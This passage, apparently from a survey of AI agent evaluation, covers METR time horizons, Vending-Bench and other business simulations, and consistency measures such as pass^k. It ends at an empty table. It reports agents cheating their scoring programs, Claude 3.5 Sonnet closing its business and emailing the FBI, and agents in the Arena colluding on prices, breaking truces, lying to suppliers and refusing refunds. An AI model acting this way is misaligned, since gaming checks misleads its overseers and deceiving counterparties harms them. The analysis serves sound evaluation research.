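In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks run on different evaluation software, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists the tasks as 157 from HCAST, five in research engineering and the 66 very short ones. The figures below come from different editions of METR's estimates. The GPT-2 value is from the original paper, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists rounded values for most of the later models.

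| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR added the figure for Mythos to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026. The figure is only a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, follows METR's rule and leaves models with such measurements out of its trend lines.

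Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Using the revised suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Doubling every 207 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.4 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17. But the original suite had given 109 days for the period since 2024, so changing the tasks and the software shortened that estimate by nearly a fifth.

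In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values when there are few results. The correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and earlier models' by less (METR, 2026).

Errors in the horizon's length matter less for forecasts than errors in its doubling time. If every estimated horizon were ten times too long, the trend would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, which is under two years at 207 days per doubling. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the estimates for all models together and leaves the slope much the same.

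In the first of two further reports published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's own index of benchmarks and doesn't measure time horizons, but it gives some independent support for a recent acceleration. METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement.

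The second report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), updated the time-horizon chart. The new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

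### Why the 80 per cent horizon is so short

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a chart of 50 per cent success does not address reliable performance "at all". METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons. In the original study, these were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues said they had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95 per cent.

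The gap can be much wider for a single model. On the original suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes for 80 per cent. The ratio is 0.09, while Ord's constant-hazard model predicts 0.32. Taken at face value, the low ratio means Claude Opus 4.5 fails on some fairly short tasks and succeeds on many long ones.

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length could produce this, as they can make a constant hazard appear to fall. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. For example, an agent might have a constant hazard within every task, but a half-life of ten hours on 70 per cent of tasks and 20 minutes on the other 30 per cent. It would succeed on about 80 per cent of 27-minute tasks and 50 per cent of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, as Claude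 Opus 4.5 does.

This invented mixture also shows why an average horizon may be a poor guide to a particular task. A user who could tell the two kinds apart could expect 80 per cent success on tasks over three hours long from the easier group, but only on tasks of up to about six minutes from the harder group. Similarly, a 50 per cent success rate may mean that the agent always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest, or that it has an even chance on every task, which is the only case where trying again helps.

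The method of fitting could also have widened the gap. The 80 per cent horizon is not a separate measurement, because METR reads it off the same two-parameter curve as the 50 per cent horizon. METR's note on limitations (2026) acknowledges that an agent's 80 per cent horizon can fall when it gets better at long tasks. In the earlier example, the agent succeeded on 80, 50 and 20 per cent of tasks at 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. Suppose a new version succeeds on 50 per cent of the four-hour tasks and does exactly as well as before on the others. With equal numbers of attempts at each length, the best-fitting curve is flatter:

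| | Success at 15 min, 1 h and 4 h | Fitted $\beta$ | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80%, 50%, 20% | 1 | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| New version | 80%, 50%, 50% | 0.47 | 2 hours 32 minutes | 8 minutes |

The new version still completes 80 per cent of the 15-minute tasks, but its estimated 80 per cent horizon has nearly halved. The remedy proposed in the note is a more flexible curve. Until METR uses one, a short 80 per cent horizon next to a long 50 per cent horizon is weak evidence that a model is unreliable on short tasks. The success rates on those tasks would be better evidence.

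### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

The original suite contained 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The revised one has 31, but METR has measured human times for only five and relies on estimates for the rest. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said the team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. The author also conceded that the time horizon, though easy to interpret, does not use data efficiently.

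This became a serious problem once models could complete most of the suite. Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires tasks that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, and METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points this out and quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate of 12 hours was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but with an interval this wide, the apparent jump could be mostly chance. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described even the revised suite as nearly saturated.

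The human times are uncertain too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that METR had timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, but 249 of those were at the very short tasks. People succeeded in only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR used only the times from the successful attempts.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for such problems. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, because tasks that many people fail are probably longer than the times from successful attempts suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This supports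 METR's greater confidence in the slope, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

Experience with a particular program also matters. When METR timed people on real changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio applied elsewhere, a two-hour horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work by someone who already knew the software. A company can therefore expect an agent to replace less of an experienced employee's time than the horizon suggests.

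### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have a definite end, and a program can check the result. Witkin's critique draws on METR's own list of differences from real work: the tasks need no interaction with other agents, few involve limited resources, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. An agent in METR's suite can usually try another approach when one fails, but an agent that has sent a wrong payment may not get another chance.

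To see how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who expects progress to stop outside clean tasks. It is a weaker reply to Witkin, because a program could score even the tasks in the messier half.

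Different tasks also produce very different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* repeats the measurement on another set of tasks and finds a horizon of 24 minutes for GPT-4, about seven times METR's estimate, and 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about three times METR's estimate. On those tasks, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. They suspected that the SWE-bench time estimates were too low for the easiest problems.

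A statement such as "this agent has a horizon of 12 hours" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of tasks in its own research that needed two to four hours of human work.

### Runs in which the agent cheats

Capable agents sometimes find ways to fool the programs that score their tasks. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR normally counts a run as failed if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. Under this rule, Sol's 50 per cent horizon was about 11.3 hours, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6.

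The estimate rose to more than 270 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as successes. If METR discarded them, it lost the data for several long tasks and the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

METR's usual rule makes sense for users, since a program that passes a faulty test without working is useless to them. As a measure of ability, the rule may be too strict, because a model that took a shortcut might have completed the task properly without it. Counting the run as a success could overstate the model's ability. Removing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would measure ability better than any rule for scoring the old runs, although the new versions may have loopholes too.

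Cheating also differs from the breakdowns of 2023. An agent may need a long, consistent series of actions to find out how the scoring works and exploit it. Such a run can be coherent throughout while serving a goal the user did not set.

METR has since used other kinds of test as well. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 relied on five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a dataset of conceptual arguments for the model to rate (METR, 2026).

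### Coherence or skill?

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it argued that agents struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps. If so, a longer horizon would mainly show greater coherence.

Failed runs give some support to this. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failures by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model:

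| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Repetition was GPT-4's most common failure but was rare in o1, which suggests that o1 was better at changing course after an error. The comparison is inexact because o1 completed more of the tasks and its failures came from harder ones. Kwa and colleagues also saw clear gains in logical reasoning and in writing code, so the longer horizon also reflects improvement in those skills.

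The suite cannot separate the two, because its longer tasks also tend to be harder. One short task, finding the shell script among four files, takes a person three seconds and requires almost no knowledge. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip. An agent that cannot write such code will fail however well it keeps to its plan.

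In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found further evidence that human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for an agent. They refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then increased steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

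This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every extra minute of human work adds the same risk of losing the plan, since a 30-minute task would then carry 15 times the risk of a two-minute one. Agents may need few extra steps for the longer tasks in that range, or the shorter ones may happen to require unusual skills, but human time alone is not enough to tell which.

A long horizon is still evidence of some coherence, because an agent that completes an eight-hour task has kept its actions consistent for as many steps as it took, though these may be far fewer than a person would need. A short horizon is more ambiguous, because it can result from either incoherence or a lack of skill. The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues avoids this ambiguity because every step requires the same skill.

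## Simulated businesses as tests of coherence over months

To separate loss of coherence from lack of skill, several benchmarks have an agent run a simulated business for months of simulated time. Most of the work in a small shop, for example, is routine: checking the stock, ordering more, filling the shelves and setting prices. If an agent does all of this correctly in its second week but has stopped by its fifteenth, it probably doesn't lack the skill. Failure on a single hard task, by contrast, could be due to lack of skill. Like the running-sum experiment, these benchmarks string together many easy steps, but the steps resemble paid work.

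A business can be hard to run even when each step is easy, so a poor result does not always mean that the agent lost coherence. An agent can restock its shelves every morning for a year and still lose money because it pays its suppliers too much.

### Vending-Bench

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, speculated that capable models had not become digital co-workers because they lacked long-term coherence. Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of the AI testing company Andon Labs, followed up his suggestion in *Vending-Bench*, which put agents in charge of a single vending machine.

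The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It uses a search engine to look for wholesalers, orders goods by email and waits a few days for delivery. A sub-agent handles the physical work, such as filling the machine, collecting cash and changing prices. Each action takes five minutes to five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

GPT-4o plays the wholesalers, using information about real companies. A formula simulates the customers, calculating each day's sales from prices, product variety, the day of the week, the season and the weather, plus random noise.

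At each step the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It has to use a scratchpad or one of two databases to keep anything older. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson planned five runs per model and scored each by the agent's final net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price. They also had one person play for five hours, with no more preparation than the models had.

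| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 | 52 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 15 | 9 |
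| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 25 | 111 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made about five times the person's profit. The person's run covered only 67 simulated days, so Claude's longer runs explain part of the gap. In its best run, Claude tracked each product's average daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the person never noticed. But Claude increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing. Every model, on average, stopped selling before the end of its run, while the person was still selling at the end.

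### A mistaken delivery

Claude's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. As in many of the failed runs, the problem began with a delivery. The supplier's confirmation email gave an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, Claude assumed the goods had come and told the sub-agent to put them in the machine. But goods could arrive later in the day, and the sub-agent found nothing and reported an error. Checking again later would have solved the problem.

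Claude treated the error as a system failure. It also misread the rules. It thought the business would end after ten days without sales, but the condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for emergency contacts and wrote to an "Executive Team" for help. At message 245, it announced that the business was closing.

The simulation kept charging $2 a day, which Claude reported as unauthorized because it considered the business closed. At message 359, it wrote an email to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". Whenever the model failed to use a tool, the scaffold sent a standard reminder to continue its mission. Claude replied that the business was dead and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. The run continued for roughly 700 more messages and ended with an empty reply.

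The agent's later steps look absurd, but they follow from the earlier ones, because a daily charge to a closed business would be suspicious. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error would probably be the agent's assumption about the delivery, which it made well before it did anything strange.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries and then failed differently. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing that it would use a tool instead of calling it. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then emailed the supplier daily threats of legal action, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second.

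Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that the business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old delivery email, noticed that the email had come after its attempt to restock, and resumed selling. Anyone who had stopped the run at message 1,000 would have recorded a permanent breakdown.

### Breakdowns and the full context window

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the agents failed because their prompts grew too long. If so, performance should decline while the history is still growing towards the 30,000-token limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its history reached the limit. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the history reached the limit and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. They concluded that the length of the input could not be the only cause.

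That correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory was full. Its mean and worst results are identical, so its figures may come from a single run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.8, and five of them stopped selling between 2 and 15 days after their memory filled. This doesn't show that the full memory caused the breakdowns either, because a model that does less each day fills its memory later and also stops selling later, which could produce a correlation by itself.

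Once the agent's memory is full, at 30,000 tokens of history, the prompt stops growing and the scaffold starts to drop the oldest messages. Claude's sales stopped after this point, which is evidence against growing prompt length as the cause. It is not evidence against lost information, because agents that broke down after losing records they needed would also stop selling after this point.

The individual runs are better evidence that memory was not the main problem. An agent that misunderstands a delivery email it has just read still has the information available. Haiku's sales stopped after eight days on average, long before its memory was full.

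Backlund and Petersson also varied the memory size, testing only GPT-4o mini. It did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 30,000, and agents with less memory generally did better, although performance also declined over time with 10,000. This fits the running-sum result in which Gemma3 12B lasted longer when it saw only recent turns. But only two of GPT-4o mini's five standard runs made a profit, and when results vary that much, a few runs at each setting could easily differ by chance.

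Another variation removed the daily fee, which left the agent with more money to spare. GPT-4o mini still sold no more than before. It tended to stop trying to make sales and get stuck waiting for the next day.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2* in November 2025, with changes based partly on its experience running real vending machines. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices or swap the goods after agreeing to a deal, and even honest ones expect the agent to negotiate. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders.

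A run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is now the bank balance at the end. The figures below come from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' report *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

| Model | Mean final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
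| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and show no sign of declining performance. In the 2025 test, the main models did much less each day after about day 120. Steady tool use, together with balances far above $500, is good evidence that the best agents now keep a routine going for a simulated year. Steady tool use alone would be weak evidence, since Haiku also sent its threats every day. The better notes and reminders may explain some of the improvement.

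The other trait the best models share is finding good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by switching suppliers. This is a business skill, and it makes the differences between profitable models hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Claude Opus 5, but it may have kept to its plan just as well and paid more for its stock.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the scores. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000.

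This reference figure is Andon Labs' calculation of what a good strategy could achieve, so it is much weaker evidence about people than a measured result would be. The designers of a simulation know things about its customers that a new player would have to discover. Reaching the figure requires a profit of about $171 a day, while the one person who played the first version, which had easier suppliers, made about $5 a day. The estimate shows roughly how much room for improvement there is in the simulation, but an ordinary shopkeeper might earn far less.

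### Simulated companies

Two benchmarks from 2026 replace the vending machine with a start-up company, which requires harder decisions. In *YC-Bench*, an agent manages employees and chooses contracts for a year, while some clients try to exploit it. Only three of the 12 models consistently finished with more than their starting capital of 200,000. The strongest predictor of success was use of a scratchpad, the only way to keep information after the scaffold cut old text from the prompt.

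Notes probably help an agent that would otherwise forget which clients had cheated it, but better models may also take more notes. The agent also has to read its notes, and in the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one.

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents a software company to run for 500 days, starting with $1 million in cash and no customers. In their best runs, only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more money than they started with, and none matched a program that followed fixed rules.

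*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vending benchmark, produced a similar result. Its agents managed 20 machines for 180 days, and four of the five finished below a rule-based program for managing stock.

A program with fixed rules always follows them, so its earnings show what perfect consistency can achieve without improvising. An agent that earns less may have abandoned a good plan or followed a worse one from the start, and changes in its behaviour during the run can help show which. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 explored many options early on, became more passive once it had built up cash, and lost all its customers partway through the simulation. It had won customers earlier, so losing them all looks more like a failure to keep the business going than a lack of skill, although the simulated market also changes over time.

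### What a profit score measures

In the first Vending-Bench, money can be a poor measure of coherence. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the person but made less profit because it set its prices too low. GPT-4o sold 11 times as many items as Claude 3.5 Haiku but finished with less money. An agent that does nothing loses only $2 a day, so it can easily finish ahead of one that works hard but overpays for its stock.

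The number of days until sales stop measures coherence more directly than the balance does, because an agent that sold goods for two months before stopping had already shown it could do the task. Backlund and Petersson also reported each model's worst run, which showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes sold nothing. Vending-Bench 2 ranks models by average balance, which can hide a collapsed run.

Each average also comes from only a few runs, five for most models on the leaderboard and six for the newest three. Claude Opus 5 scored $245 more than Claude Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs gives margins of error of $2,094 and $1,181, so the order of the two could be due to chance. The difference between GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.3 is much too large to be due to chance.

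The simulated people are another weakness. Chen and colleagues object that a language model playing the supplier can reward an agent for promises no real supplier would accept. An agent that gets a discount in Vending-Bench may therefore have become better at persuading another language model. Chen and colleagues used explicit rules for nearly everything in their own simulation.

A formula set customer demand in the first Vending-Bench, but GPT-4o chose the formula's main values, including price sensitivity. Shi and colleagues based demand in AutoVend on sales records from 99 real machines. Their simulation came within 0.7 per cent of total sales over eight weeks of held-back data, but they still had to assume how customers respond to price changes. A balance of $15,000 in any of these simulations is useful for comparing agents but doesn't predict what a real machine would earn.

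### The competition of July 2026

The prompt for Vending-Bench 2 tells agents that they "will be judged solely on" their bank balance. Andon Labs also runs an "Arena" version, in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. In July 2026 it matched Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw them only under human pseudonyms.

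GPT-5.6 Sol won the simulated vending competition with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 won with an average balance of $11,182, but that figure is its average from the solo test.

The agents colluded but did not keep their agreements. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Claude recognized at one point that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. Claude also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.

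An agent may break an agreement because it forgot what it promised, which would be a failure of coherence, or because it decided to, and the number of broken truces does not distinguish the two. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the figure on purpose. Claude Opus 5.5 lied by this standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. That deception required accurate records and careful arithmetic, so greater coherence would not have prevented it.

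More honest models do not consistently earn more or less in these tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. However, GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in the solo test, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part in it, but it lied to suppliers and refused refunds.

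## Consistency across repeated runs

In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than any other model, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Because a single run can turn out much worse than the average, a user who wants to rely on an agent also needs to know how often it succeeds when it repeats the same task.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Both are averages over tasks. If there are $T$ tasks and the agent succeeds on task $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

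$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i^{\,k}.$$

Pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate when there is only one attempt. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code with thorough tests, while pass^k suits work like customer service, where every attempt affects somebody.

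Three invented agents show how much the average leaves out:

| Success on each task | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | nearly 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time on every task has a chance of $0.9^8$, or 43 per cent, of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task. Another agent with the same average always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on the rest. Its chance of eight successes is 100 per cent on the first half and $0.8^8$, or 17 per cent, on the second, which averages 58 per cent. In general, if an agent's average success rate is $p$, its pass^k (the chance of succeeding on all $k$ attempts at a task, averaged over tasks) lies between $p^k$ and $p$. It is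 lowest when the agent has the same chance on every task and highest when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and never on others. Such an agent is also easier to use, because people can learn which tasks to do themselves.

Researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. The unbiased estimates for one task are

$$\widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

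The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, there are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten, and only nine avoid the failed run, so the estimate is 20 per cent. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead gives answers that are too high on average. For an agent with a true success rate of 90 per cent, that method would average 55 per cent over many ten-run experiments, when the right answer is 43. Counting groups gives an unbiased estimate, but it is very noisy for a single task and becomes useful only as an average over many tasks.

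### τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k to test customer-service agents. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a company's database, and GPT-4 plays the customer. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. The shop allows either a return or an exchange on an order, but not both, and the customer prefers whichever saves her more money. The agent has to tell her how much each option would save and then return the bottle. A program checks that the final database matches the only correct outcome and that the agent's replies contain the two amounts. It doesn't check every policy rule, so an agent can pass even if it returns the bottle without first asking the customer to confirm.

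GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded in 61.2 per cent of attempts at the shop tasks and 35.2 per cent at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25 per cent. If its chance of success had been 61.2 per cent on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2 per cent, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. Still, a shop could have relied on it for no more than about a quarter of these requests.

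Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the customer worded the same request differently each time. The low pass^8 therefore partly reflects how sensitive the agent was to the way a conversation unfolded. They read 36 failed shop runs and found that more than half involved a wrong detail in a database command or wrong information for the customer. In 19 per cent, the agent dealt with only part of the request, for example by correcting a wrong address in one order when the customer wanted it corrected in all of them. These partial failures look more like a loss of coherence, but they were not the main problem.

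*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a later version, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools. This is closer to technical support, where the agent has to rely on someone else to carry out part of the plan.

### Reliability since 2024

Newer models succeed more often but don't necessarily behave the same way each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this at Princeton University with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 public questions and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. Earlier research had found mistakes in the other 24 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys. A wrong key lowers an agent's score but can also make the agent look consistent, because it fails every time.

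Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, Rabanser and colleagues divided reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in all:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs.
- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
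- Safety is how rarely the agent breaks rules, such as refunding the right amount, and how little harm it does when it breaks them.

Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose faster. Even the newest models' outcomes were only modestly consistent. Across repeated runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

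Inconsistent results would matter less if agents could identify their wrong answers, since a person could then check only those. Recent models' average confidence is closer to their actual success rate than earlier models' was. But their ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones improved only on τ-bench, and on GAIA it got worse in some of the newest models.

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. For a task with an observed success rate of $\hat p$, they score outcome consistency as $(2\hat p-1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They chose this formula so that consistency would not depend on accuracy. But an agent that improves from 20 to 80 per cent on every task scores 0.36 both before and after, although its chance of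 five successes in a row rises from 0.03 to 33 per cent. Consistency scores can therefore stay flat while the agent becomes much more useful.

The overall score also had little room to rise, because most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics. Both limitations make the gap between the accuracy and reliability trends hard to interpret. The more direct result is that models that can solve a task still often fail it on another attempt, even at temperature 0 where that setting is available.

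### Longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, examined whether repeated attempts become less reliable as tasks get longer. They used 396 tasks, split equally among software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four bands by how long a person would need. Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs.

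They define a "reliability decay curve" as pass^k in each band, but most of their published results are average success rates and a score for partial completion, which they call graceful degradation. To calculate this score, they divided every task into three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1, then added the weights of the subtasks the agent completed. In one task, the agent has to speed up a program that makes too many database queries. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that finds and fixes the cause but damages the data and fails the tests scores 0.60, whereas it would score zero on a pass-or-fail measure.

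These are the results with the ReAct scaffold:

| Model | Success, up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min | Partial completion, over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
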